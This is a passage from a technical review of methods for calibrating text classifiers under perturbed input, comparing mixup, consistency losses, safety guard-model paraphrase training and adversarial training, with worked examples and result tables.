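| Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 20.5 → 1.23 | 7.51 → 1.28 | 7.44 → 1.65 |

Before scaling, strong mixup (α = 1) made calibration much worse on the two datasets where ECE started low and improved it on the two where ECE started high. Weak mixup improved calibration on all four. Thulasidasan and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, where ECE was 0.023 without mixup, 0.019 with α = 0.4 and 0.1 with α = 1. They attributed the high ECE at α = 1 to underconfidence.

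There is also a theoretical argument. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, analysed a simple classifier for two clouds of points centred at θ and −θ. It estimates θ by averaging n training examples, after reversing the sign of those in the second class, and its confidence in the first class is

1 / (1 + exp(−2 × θ_est · x / σ²))

where σ² is the variance within each cloud. Noise in the training examples adds about σ² × p/n to the squared length of the estimate, where p is the number of parameters. The larger p is relative to n, the more extreme the confidence becomes. Mixup shortens the estimate. They proved that a suitable amount of mixup lowers ECE when p is comparable to n, and that mixup raises ECE when p is very small compared with n, because the estimate was already about the right length.

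In this simple model, temperature scaling can do everything mixup does. If the two labels are equally common and α is 1, mixup shortens the estimate by a third, which divides every logit by 1.5, as a temperature of 1.5 would.

The explanation is less convincing for BERT on new domains. The ordinary model already had an ECE of 7.09% on MNLI and 8.51% on TwitterPPDB, similar to values at which mixup helped in other studies, yet mixup made both worse. If the ordinary model was overconfident and the mixup model underconfident, Park and Caragea's accuracy figures imply that mixup cut average confidence from about 81% to 50% on MNLI, but only from about 93% to 81% on SNLI. That is possible, but merely softening labels would probably not have such an uneven effect.

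ECE cannot settle this because it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *ADC-RANet* (2026), which applies mixup to image networks, first subtracts accuracy from average confidence to confirm that the networks are overconfident. The same subtraction would show which way mixup pushed BERT. A proper test would train one model on one task for 1, 3, 5 and 10 passes over the training data, with and without mixup. Park and Caragea also took their figures for ordinary training from Desai and Durrett rather than retraining those models, so small differences in the training code could explain some of the gap.

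Overconfidence may affect only some classes. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) proposes applying mixup only to the classes on which an image network is currently overconfident. The method is meant to prevent the underconfidence that results from averaging several mixup-trained networks, since mixup and averaging both lower confidence.

### Mixup and temperature scaling together

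Temperature scaling changes how mixup compares with ordinary training. In Wang and colleagues' image tests, mixup had lower ECE than ordinary training in nearly 60% of comparisons before scaling, but higher ECE in about 82% after scaling. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms that mixup can be worse than ordinary training when both use a fitted temperature.

Soft labels seem to be responsible for the higher ECE after temperature scaling. Wang and colleagues showed mathematically that mixup pulls every label towards the average label and then adds random variation. With two equally common labels and α = 0.4, the average target for the correct label is 0.92, the same as label smoothing with β = 0.16. Wang and colleagues then trained networks with parts of mixup removed. The two versions that kept soft labels had much higher ECE after temperature scaling than the two that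 kept the original labels. This is consistent with the finding of Thulasidasan and colleagues that the benefit of mixup depends on soft labels. Soft labels lower confidence, which improves the raw ECE of an overconfident model, but they also seem to remove differences in confidence that temperature scaling could have used.

Mixup may still have an advantage when the correct label is truly uncertain. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) considers data in which similar inputs can belong to different classes. A network that fits such training data perfectly reports confidence near 1 almost everywhere. Temperature scaling then has to push all its predictions towards chance, whereas mixup can still give good calibration. Heavy typos create this kind of overlap, because a review whose key word is unreadable could be positive or negative. Mixup is therefore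 worth testing on noisy text, which the study did not do.

### Pairing easy examples with hard ones

Park and Caragea's guided mixup chooses the examples to blend instead of pairing them at random. It has four steps:

1. Train the model and record each example's margin after every pass, meaning the logit of the correct label minus the highest other logit. Average the margins over all passes and split the training set at the median into an easy half and a hard half.
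2. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit and drop the signs. They call the resulting list of numbers a saliency map.
3. From the opposite half, choose the example with the most similar map and the one with the least similar map, and blend the original with each of them.
4. Train on 0.8 times the loss on the original example plus 0.1 times the loss on each blend.

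The similar partner was meant to improve calibration on the training domain and the dissimilar one on new domains. Before temperature scaling, guided mixup had lower ECE than ordinary training on all six BERT test sets, with almost the same accuracy. After scaling, the two methods had about the same ECE on the training domains and MNLI, but guided mixup had much lower ECE on TwitterPPDB (3.16% against 7.15%) and HellaSWAG (4.11% against 12.83%).

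The next table shows how removing one component at a time changed BERT's ECE before temperature scaling. All versions in the table also used label smoothing.

| Version | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.85 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 5.37 | 4.26 |
| Random halves instead of easy and hard | 2.74 | 4.43 | 2.15 | 7.74 | 9.08 | 11.45 |
| Random partners from the opposite half | 2.34 | 5.97 | 4.19 | 9.51 | 6.03 | 7.91 |
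| No dissimilar partner | 0.60 | 1.51 | 4.33 | 4.91 | 8.33 | 12.60 |
| No similar partner | 3.76 | 2.88 | 5.58 | 8.38 | 7.67 | 18.91 |

Removing the dissimilar partner hurt calibration on every new domain, where it was meant to help, and improved calibration on SNLI and QQP. The similar partner was useful beyond the training domains too, since removing it did the most damage on HellaSWAG.

The case for the saliency step is weaker. The gradient with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so the map has only one number per label and no information about which words mattered. QQP has two labels, whose gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Without the signs, all maps point in the same direction and every pair of examples is equally similar. If the method worked as the paper describes, its choice of partners on QQP was arbitrary. Yet replacing them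 with random partners raised ECE from 1.70% to 5.97% for BERT and lowered it from 2.18% to 0.98% for RoBERTa. Differences between training runs, or some other change in the setup, are more likely than the saliency step to explain these results.

On SNLI, both versions with a random component had an ECE below 3%, compared with 7.92% for input mixup with label smoothing. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving the original examples 80% of the weight in the loss. A control with random halves, random partners and the same weights would show how much of it comes from the weighting, and would be far simpler to use.

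### Samples close to the training data

Kong and colleagues took a different approach because a blend of two distant examples may not resemble any real text. Real text produces only a small part of all possible embeddings, and they call this part the data manifold. For each training example, their method creates one artificial sample intended to stay on the manifold and one intended to leave it.

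The on-manifold sample starts as the example's embedding x plus a little random noise. The method picks another example from the same batch and takes one gradient step to bring the sample's BERT features closer to that example's. The step moves each coordinate by a fixed amount, δ_on, and the method then clips the result so that no coordinate is more than δ_on from its original value. The label moves a tenth of the way towards the other example's label. If a post about hockey is paired with one about medicine, its new label is 0.9 for hockey and 0.1 for medicine.

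The off-manifold sample also starts near x, but one gradient step moves it in the direction that raises the loss, to a larger distance δ_off. It has no label. Training instead pushes the model to spread its probability evenly over all classes there. With x′ for the first sample, y′ for its label and x″ for the second sample, the full loss is

loss = −log p_y(x) + λ_on × KL(y′, p(x′)) − λ_off × H(p(x″))

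The KL term measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the softened label, and H is the entropy. Both weights were 1, δ_on was 0.0001, and δ_off was 0.001.

Kong and colleagues compared the method with eight alternatives on three text collections: 20 Newsgroups (20NG), scientific articles from Web of Science (WOS), and questions from Yahoo. Each collection also had a version with some classes left out of training. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over five runs.

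| Method | 20NG, 15 classes | 20NG | WOS, 100 classes | WOS | Yahoo, 8 classes | Yahoo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 9.24 | 11.61 | 6.81 | 6.74 | 10.11 | 10.54 | 9.18 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.42 | 8.17 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.18 | 4.24 | 5.01 |
| Dropout during testing | 6.88 | 9.17 | 4.00 | 3.55 | 6.54 | 6.72 | 6.14 |
| Label smoothing | 4.35 | 6.15 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.89 | 3.61 | 4.67 |
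| Entropy penalty | 7.16 | 6.10 | 3.74 | 3.35 | 3.42 | 2.96 | 4.46 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 9.07 | 11.28 | 7.27 | 6.76 | 10.96 | 7.92 | 8.88 |
| Input mixup | 5.98 | 9.02 | 4.72 | 4.21 | 4.60 | 5.18 | 5.62 |
| Last-layer mixup | 5.04 | 7.78 | 6.48 | 6.68 | 7.01 | 6.07 | 6.51 |
| On- and off-manifold samples | 3.69 | 4.43 | 3.24 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The new method was best on five of the six datasets, and the entropy penalty was best on the full Yahoo set. Both kinds of mixup helped on every dataset except for a near tie on WOS. This again fits the idea that mixup helps overconfident models, since BERT trained for 5 or 10 passes and started with high ECE. But on average, mixup did worse than temperature scaling, which needs no retraining. The table has no results for the new losses or kinds of training data combined with a fitted temperature, so it does not show how they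 would rank after scaling.

The ablation shows which part improved calibration. The third column measures, from 0 to 100, how well low confidence identifies film reviews, which belong to none of the newsgroup classes.

| Samples used | ECE, 20NG with 15 classes | ECE, 20NG | Flagging film reviews, 20NG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.24 | 11.61 | 21.65 |
| Off-manifold only | 6.51 | 7.98 | 55.40 |
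| On-manifold only, δ_on = 0.01 | 2.77 | 5.00 | 35.80 |
| On-manifold only, δ_on = 0.001 | 3.52 | 4.43 | 38.00 |
| On-manifold only, δ_on = 0.0001 | 4.48 | 6.76 | 43.87 |
| On-manifold only, δ_on = 0.00001 | 4.69 | 6.35 | 35.70 |
| Both, δ_on = 0.0001 | 3.69 | 4.43 | 63.92 |

With a larger δ_on, the on-manifold samples alone matched or beat the full method on ECE. The off-manifold samples mostly helped the model recognize text from unseen classes. They are also risky to tune, because when δ_off was too small, they stayed too close to real text and the model became underconfident.

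At the smallest distances, the on-manifold samples amount to little more than label smoothing. The input barely moves, while a tenth of the label goes to the class of a random partner. Averaged over many partners, this spreads the tenth across the classes in proportion to how common they are. This is consistent with the results on the 15-class dataset, where ECE was 4.48% with δ_on = 0.0001 and 4.35% with ordinary label smoothing. ECE fell to 2.77% only when the samples moved further towards their partners.

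For perturbed text, a developer should start with the on-manifold part alone, because training the model to be unsure of all slightly unusual text would make it underconfident on misspelled reviews that it can still classify. The off-manifold part makes more sense for text too damaged for any answer to be recovered.

### Larger models and perturbed text

Mixup ought to suit fine-tuned large language models. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) notes that fine-tuning often makes these models overconfident even when their answers are wrong. However, recent calibration research on mixup, such as *CalibrateMix* (2025), still focuses on images.

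In *SFTMix*, the closest work on larger models, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used mixup to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B to follow instructions. They first trained a reference model and split the training examples into the half it gave higher probability and the half it gave lower probability. They then paired examples from the two halves and blended their final-layer hidden states and next-token targets at each position, so a target might be 60% "Paris" and 40% "because". They added the loss on these blends to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.2.

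Xiao and colleagues' mixup method improved instruction-following scores and raised average accuracy on medical questions by about 1.5 points. It also reduced the spread of confidence by 7%, but "confidence" here means the probability the model assigns to a whole training response, not the probability that an answer is right. They did not report ECE, so their results do not show whether mixup calibrates a large language model.

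At least one study has tested mixup on perturbed text, but it measured only accuracy. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020, *Better Robustness by More Coverage*) attacked BERT and RoBERTa with synonym swaps, generating new attacks against each trained model. On IMDb reviews under the TextFooler attack, mixup of hidden states raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 6% to 21%. Adding attacked examples to the training set and mixing those as well raised it to 52%. Mixup alone did not help BERT, whose accuracy under the same attack fell from 1.6% to zero, and it made little difference to RoBERTa on news topics. Even at 21% accuracy, RoBERTa would be badly overconfident unless its average confidence on the attacked reviews was also close to 21%.

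The most encouraging evidence on confidence under noise again comes from images, where Thulasidasan and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to photographs. A network trained with mixup lost accuracy more slowly than one trained ordinarily, and its confidence fell gradually along with its accuracy. The ordinary network's confidence dropped at first but rose again as the images became noisier. This result may not carry over to typos, because the embeddings of broken tokens need not lie between two training examples.

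A useful first experiment would train four versions of one model: with ordinary data, with mixup, with noisy text, and with both mixup and noisy text. The developer would fit a separate temperature for each version on clean text, then compare its average confidence with its accuracy at every noise level. Mixup would be worth adding if confidence followed the drop in accuracy more closely in a model trained with mixup than in the matching model trained without it.

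## Consistency losses between clean and perturbed inputs

Unlike mixup, which blends different examples, a consistency loss uses the fact that a clean input and its perturbed version have the same answer. During training, the model processes both versions, and the loss includes a penalty on the difference between the two outputs. The penalty needs no labels, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled text.

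### The objective

Let p be the model's output probabilities for the clean input and p′ those for the perturbed one. The general objective is

loss = task loss + λ × D(p, p′)

The task loss is usually the ordinary loss on labelled examples, and λ is the weight of the penalty. D is a divergence, a measure that is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The most common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

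KL(p, p′) = Σ_k p_k × log(p_k / p′_k)

Swapping p and p′ gives a different value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric because it compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + p′)/2:

JS(p, p′) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(p′, m)

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on a clean film review and 0.6 on a misspelled copy.

| Divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | Value |
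|---|---|
| KL(clean, perturbed) | 0.226 |
| KL(perturbed, clean) | 0.311 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.063 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two outputs can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the KL divergence has no upper limit. If a typo turns an output of (0.999, 0.001) into (0.001, 0.999), the KL divergence is 6.9 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.69. A few such pairs could dominate training with KL, and they may well be pairs in which the edit changed the correct answer.

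### R-Drop and AugMix

*R-Drop* (Liang, Wu et al., 2021) was one of two early methods that made this kind of penalty popular. It runs each input through the model twice with different random dropout, leaving the text unchanged, and penalizes the average of the two KL directions between the output distributions. BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, rose from 82.85 to 84.06. The best penalty weight varied by task. It was 5 for translation, where 10 did worse, and was chosen from 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for GLUE. The main experiments did not measure calibration.

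In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) made two altered copies of each training image by blending several chains of random edits, and penalized the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the network's outputs for the original and both copies. They tested four networks on 15 kinds of corruption not used in training. Their calibration measure resembles ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root of the average.

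| Training | Calibration error, clean images | Calibration error, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Mixup | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Mixup improved calibration on corrupted images but worsened it on clean ones, as one would expect from a method that lowers confidence everywhere. AugMix improved calibration on both. Its consistency loss may not be the reason, because the comparison with and without that loss measured only the error rate (11.2% with it and 13.1% without it on corrupted images, for one network).

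### Which output should move

Training can reduce a penalty on the difference between two outputs by changing either one. To control which output the penalty changes, developers stop the gradient on one side, so the training software treats that output as a constant when it updates the weights.

If the loss is KL(p, p′) and the clean output is held constant, the gradient on the perturbed logit for label k is p′_k − p_k. This is the usual cross-entropy gradient with the clean output in place of the label. In the film review example, it is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for "positive", so training raises the confidence on the misspelled copy. If the perturbed output is held constant instead, the gradient on the clean logit for "positive" is about +0.16, so training lowers the confidence on the clean review. If neither output is held constant, training moves the two outputs towards each other.

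The clean output is usually the better one to hold constant, since the model is more often right on clean text. *AlphaMatch* (2020) suggests that this works better in practice because information passes only from the clean input to the altered one, so the penalty interferes less with learning from labels. The clean output can still drift, because both outputs come from the same weights.

The choice of divergence also matters when a perturbation destroys information. Suppose a perturbation turns many clean reviews into the same garbled text, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 on 70% of the originals and 0.01 on the other 30%. If those outputs are calibrated, about 70% of the reviews are positive. With the clean outputs held constant, each penalty is lowest at a different confidence on the garbled text.

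| Penalty | Probability of "positive" at the minimum |
|---|---|
| KL(clean, perturbed) | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.80 |
| KL(perturbed, clean) | 0.86 |
| Absolute difference in probability | 0.99 |

Only the first gives the right confidence, because it amounts to NLL with the clean outputs as soft labels. The others leave the model 10 to 29 points overconfident. So a consistency loss can teach tracking as well as invariance if the clean outputs are calibrated, the penalty has the right form, and the model does not memorize which original each garbled review came from.

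### Confident mistakes have no penalty

A consistency loss can't correct a mistake that the model makes on both inputs. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "positive" for both the clean and the misspelled version of a negative review, every divergence between the two outputs is zero.

The same is true of a whole dataset. If the penalty falls to zero on every pair, each perturbed input has the same predicted label and confidence as its clean version. The correct answer is also the same, so accuracy, average confidence and ECE must be equal on clean and perturbed inputs. The penalty makes predictions invariant but doesn't calibrate them, so a model that is 12 points overconfident on clean text will be 12 points overconfident on misspelled text too.

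The consistency penalty is rarely zero on new inputs, and the model may keep its confidence high on misspelled text while misreading some of it.

### Collapse

A model can also minimize the consistency penalty by ignoring its input. The divergence is zero if the model outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every input, or (0.99, 0.01) for every input. ECE can fail to reveal the problem with a constant (0.5, 0.5) output if the model is right half the time.

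Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report the second kind of collapse in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, on pairs of paraphrased yes-or-no questions. When the average of the two KL directions was the only loss, the model came to answer "Yes" to every question within one pass through the data, and accuracy fell to chance.

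They then added the ordinary label loss on both questions, with equal weight. The share of questions whose answer changed under paraphrase fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions out of 158. The average change in the gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores fell from 1.63 to 0.33. They did not measure calibration, and a smaller change in the gap does not imply that the model is calibrated. Dividing all the logits by 5 would have reduced this change by about as much without changing any answers.

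Partial collapse is harder to notice. If every output moves halfway towards uniform, the film review outputs become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.55, 0.45). The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them falls by 81%, from 0.063 to 0.012, although the model still chooses the same labels and handles misspelled text no better. A larger λ rewards this flattening more. Flatter outputs also lower confidence, so a consistency loss can raise or lower ECE for reasons unrelated to perturbation.

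Without labels, collapse has to be prevented in other ways. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained T0, a model that follows written task descriptions, to agree with itself across different prompts for the same task. They stopped the gradient on one side and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The model still collapsed eventually on some datasets. They therefore chose when to stop training by Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much the prompts agree beyond chance:

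kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 95% of all answers are "yes", two prompts agree about 90% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so 92% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.16. On RTE, the method raised accuracy from 64.6% to 75.2% without labels.

### Labels, calibration terms and better targets

A label loss on both inputs prevents complete collapse, because a constant output can't fit the labels. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method for language models that adds a Jensen–Shannon penalty to the ordinary loss on clean and perturbed requests. However, the consistency penalty transfers any overconfidence that the ordinary loss produces to the perturbed inputs. Adding a term that penalizes the gap between confidence and accuracy would address this directly.

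Another option is to correct the target. A developer can train a model on clean data, fit its temperature, freeze it, and use its scaled outputs as the targets for a second model. If the first model has 95% confidence in a group of answers but only 85% are right, scaling can bring the targets near 85%. Frozen targets also prevent collapse, since they vary between inputs and a constant output can't match them all. The second model should learn these targets on clean inputs as well, or its confidence will differ between clean and perturbed text.

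The target could instead combine the model's outputs on several paraphrases. *Mapping from Meaning* found that sampling answers across paraphrases improved calibration without lowering accuracy, and that a sample from a new paraphrase was more informative than another sample from the same paraphrase. It combined answers only at inference and did not train on them. When the combined output is used as a training target, the method of combining matters a great deal.

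### Training safety classifiers on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, applied a consistency loss to guard models, which classify chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. One guard model assigned a 98% probability of being safe to the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" but only 41% to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations."

They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to paraphrase text from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. The same model then checked whether the paraphrases preserved the meaning. Next, they trained six guard models with LoRA, without labels, to give all versions of a reply the same score. For n versions with safety probabilities p_i and a common target t, the loss was

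loss = (1/n) × Σ_i |p_i − t|

Computing the target takes three steps:

1. Convert each probability to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
2. Calculate Bowley's skewness from the quartiles of the logits: (Q3 + Q1 − 2 × median) / (Q3 − Q1). It is positive when the high scores are more spread out than the low ones.
3. Use the 25th percentile as the target if the scores are skewed towards high values, the 75th if they are skewed towards low values, and the 40th if they are roughly symmetric.

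Suppose five versions of a reply score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. The skewness is about 0.8, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.35, and the reply counts as unsafe. With the mean, 0.56, as the target, it would have counted as safe.

The next table shows how often at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict on a reply, before and after training. Accuracy and ECE are measured on BeaverTails, a separate set of replies with human safety labels.

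| Model | "Unsafe" verdicts reversed | "Safe" verdicts reversed | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
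| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |

Reversals of "unsafe" verdicts fell for every model, but reversals of "safe" verdicts rose for five of the six. Pinneri and Louizos's main figure is a larger reduction of about 58%, which they calculated by sorting replies into three confidence ranges and averaging the reversal rates of the three. That average fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. But temperature scaling alone lowered it to 21.1% by moving replies between ranges, even though it cannot change a verdict. Such moves do not affect the rates in the table.

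They also tested the models on styles not used in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Among replies that a model had confidently rated unsafe, reversals fell for all six models. Among those confidently rated safe, reversals fell for three models and rose for the other three. For Granite Guardian 8B, they rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. The test did not include ECE.

Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs that the checking model accepted were true matches. Accepting only pairs with very high confidence raised this share to 92%, but missed over 90% of the true matches. In one of the published examples, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a weaker instruction.

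### Why calibration improved

Pinneri and Louizos report that training lowered ECE by up to 40%, although the loss has no calibration term. The largest fall in their detailed results is 35%, for the smaller Llama Guard. ECE fell for four models and rose for both Granite Guardians, nearly doubling for the smaller one. They took all of these measurements on original replies, so we can't tell from them whether confidence matched accuracy on paraphrases.

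The result may simply reflect that training made the outputs less extreme, rather than the deep connection between consistency and calibration that the researchers infer from it. The fitted temperature for the Llama Guards fell from 5.0 to about 3 after training, so they became less overconfident. The Granite Guardians were already close to calibrated, with temperatures of 1.13 and 0.96. Training lowered these to 0.75 and 0.57, so they became underconfident. Less extreme outputs would therefore explain both the improvements and the failures.

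Comparing targets also weakens the case for a deep connection between consistency and calibration. With the same loss, average ECE over the six models was 0.273 with a mean target and 0.287 with a median target, against 0.273 without training. Only the skew-based target lowered it, to 0.242, so consistency alone was evidently not enough to improve calibration. The skew-based target often lies below the middle of the scores, so it pushes the models towards "unsafe", which may have corrected a tendency to rate too many replies as safe. The gains in accuracy fit this explanation, as does the drop in accuracy with the mean target, which pushed scores towards "safe".

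Temperature scaling gave lower ECE on the trained models than on the original ones in five of the six cases. For the larger Llama Guard, ECE was 0.118 with training and scaling and 0.174 with scaling alone. However, the search for a temperature stopped at 5.0, and the original Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models all reached that limit, so a higher temperature might have lowered their ECE further. Only the Granite Guardian models had temperatures inside the range both before and after training. Adding training to scaling lowered ECE from 0.087 to 0.045 for the larger Granite Guardian and raised it from 0.056 to 0.073 for the smaller one.

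A better control would fit both a scale and a shift to the original model's logits, which would correct overconfidence and a bias towards "safe" without any consistency training. Measuring ECE separately on original and paraphrased BeaverTails replies would then show whether consistency training had a further effect. The human labels would still apply to any paraphrase that passed a proper check.

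### Penalizing instability only when the model is confident

An ordinary consistency loss penalizes any difference between outputs, even when the model has already reported low confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a penalty that allows for this. Let S be the average divergence between the clean output and the outputs for several perturbed versions, and let H be the entropy of the clean output. The penalty is

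max(0, S − λ × H)

They add this penalty to the task loss and an ordinary consistency loss. With λ = 1 and KL(clean, perturbed) as the divergence, a clean output of (0.9, 0.1) and a perturbed output of (0.6, 0.4) give S = 0.226 and H = 0.325, so the penalty is zero. If the clean output is (0.99, 0.01) instead, S rises to 0.459 and H falls to 0.056, so the penalty is 0.403. The model can lower the penalty by making its outputs agree or by becoming less confident on the clean input.

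This penalty sensibly discourages high confidence in fragile answers, but it does not make confidence track accuracy, because it never compares the two. If the model is confidently wrong on every version, S is zero and so is the penalty. The accompanying consistency loss stops the gradient on the perturbed side, so the clean output moves towards the perturbed one, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

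Hiremath and Hiremath claim to prove that their score limits the risk under the worst perturbation, but the proof has a gap. It derives a bound from the largest divergence over all perturbations, then replaces that maximum with the average, S, which can't be larger and is usually smaller. If nine paraphrases leave the output unchanged and a tenth produces a divergence of 0.5, the average is only 0.05, and the bound may not hold. The theorem also defines risk as the expected error if the model's own probabilities were correct, so a model that is confidently wrong counts as having almost no risk.

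The experiments lack a named model or dataset, so nobody can check or repeat them, and the reported improvements should not count as evidence. The idea still needs a test on a named model, with temperature scaling and an ordinary consistency loss as baselines.

Evaluations can also measure stability without measuring calibration. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between outputs under small input changes as a measure of robustness. The thesis is mainly about attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, and its basic indicators are how often attacks succeed and transfer between models, not whether confidence matches accuracy.

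## What ordinary adversarial training does to confidence

A consistency loss usually uses perturbations that a program picks at random or another model writes. Adversarial training instead searches for the perturbation that raises the model's loss the most and trains the model on it. This can make text classifiers harder to fool, but the few measurements on text suggest it barely reduces their overconfidence.

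### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimize

average over examples (x, y) of [ max over allowed x′ of loss(x′, y) ]

where x is an input, y is its label and x′ is a perturbed version of x. The loss is usually NLL.

The maximum is hard to find for text. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, point out that a sentence of m words with n substitutes for each word has (n + 1)^m versions. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has about 3.7 quadrillion. Attacks avoid checking every version, but running one on every example at every training step is still too slow.

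Many methods therefore perturb the embeddings, where the gradient shows which direction raises the loss. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Add a small random vector δ to the embeddings of the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and move δ a short way in that direction.
3. If δ is now longer than a set limit, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, often five, then update the weights to lower the loss on both the clean and the perturbed input.

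FreeLB uses a similar search but also trains on the intermediate points. In both methods, the perturbed embeddings usually match no real word, so the model may learn to resist changes that can't occur in real text. Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC) stays closer to real text by replacing each word's embedding with a blend of its synonyms' embeddings, and it searches for the most harmful blend.

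The simplest method is to attack an ordinary model once and add the examples that fool it to the training set. These examples are real text, but they target the old model's weaknesses rather than those of the model being trained.

Searching for adversarial perturbations makes training much slower. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) found that PGD multiplied RoBERTa's training time by 4 to 10, depending on the dataset, and FreeLB multiplied it by 2 to 3.

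### Why the worst-case loss does not ask for calibration

Minimizing NLL pushes the model's probabilities to match how often each label is correct among the training inputs. An attacker who knows the labels changes which inputs the model trains on.

Suppose half of all film reviews use the word "solid" and half use "decent", and that 90% of the first group and 60% of the second are positive. Ordinary training loss is lowest when the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for "solid" reviews and 0.60 for "decent" ones. If an attacker can swap the two words, and the model gives "positive" a higher probability for "solid", the attacker can raise the loss by writing "decent" in every positive review and "solid" in every negative one. The worst-case loss is lowest when the probability is 0.75 for both words. On clean reviews, the model is then 15 points underconfident about "solid" and 15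 points overconfident about "decent", but ECE is zero because overall accuracy is also 75%.

The worst-case loss used in adversarial training pushes the model towards invariance and makes it discard evidence that an attacker could alter. More extreme predictions still lower this loss, so the usual cause of overconfidence remains.

Using the label to choose the perturbation has another drawback, which Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* The perturbed input can give the label away. In the example, every attacked review containing "decent" is positive, and a model could learn that shortcut and become confident for a reason that won't hold on real reviews. Dong and colleagues instead choose the x′ that changes the model's own prediction the most, and minimize

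loss = −log p_y(x) + β × KL(p(x), p(x′))

This is a consistency loss with a worst-case perturbation, so it doesn't penalize a model for being confidently wrong in the same way on both the clean and perturbed inputs either. Virtual adversarial training, which uses the same idea, hardly changed ECE in the comparison by Kong and colleagues.

### Confidence on clean and attacked reviews

Raina and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on confidence. They also trained their DeBERTa film-review classifier with several kinds of adversarial training on the same dataset, Rotten Tomatoes, and ran the same synonym attack, Probability Weighted Word Saliency (PWWS), on each version. The table shows percentages averaged over three training runs. Each gap is average confidence minus accuracy, and the last row shows the ordinary model with a temperature fitted on clean reviews.

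| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean confidence | Clean gap | Attacked accuracy | Attacked confidence | Attacked gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 97.1 | 8.1 | 20.4 | 86.0 | 65.6 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 97.6 | 9.3 | 26.7 | 87.3 | 60.6 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 97.5 | 9.7 | 23.5 | 87.0 | 63.5 |
| Ordinary + temperature | 89.0 | 90.4 | 1.4 | 20.5 | 75.9 | 55.4 |

These results only weakly support the claim that adversarial training worsens calibration on clean text, which is separate from the claim that it fails to repair calibration on perturbed text. The calibration gap on clean text grew by 1 to 2 points, which is not much more than the variation between training runs, and a fitted temperature could probably remove it.

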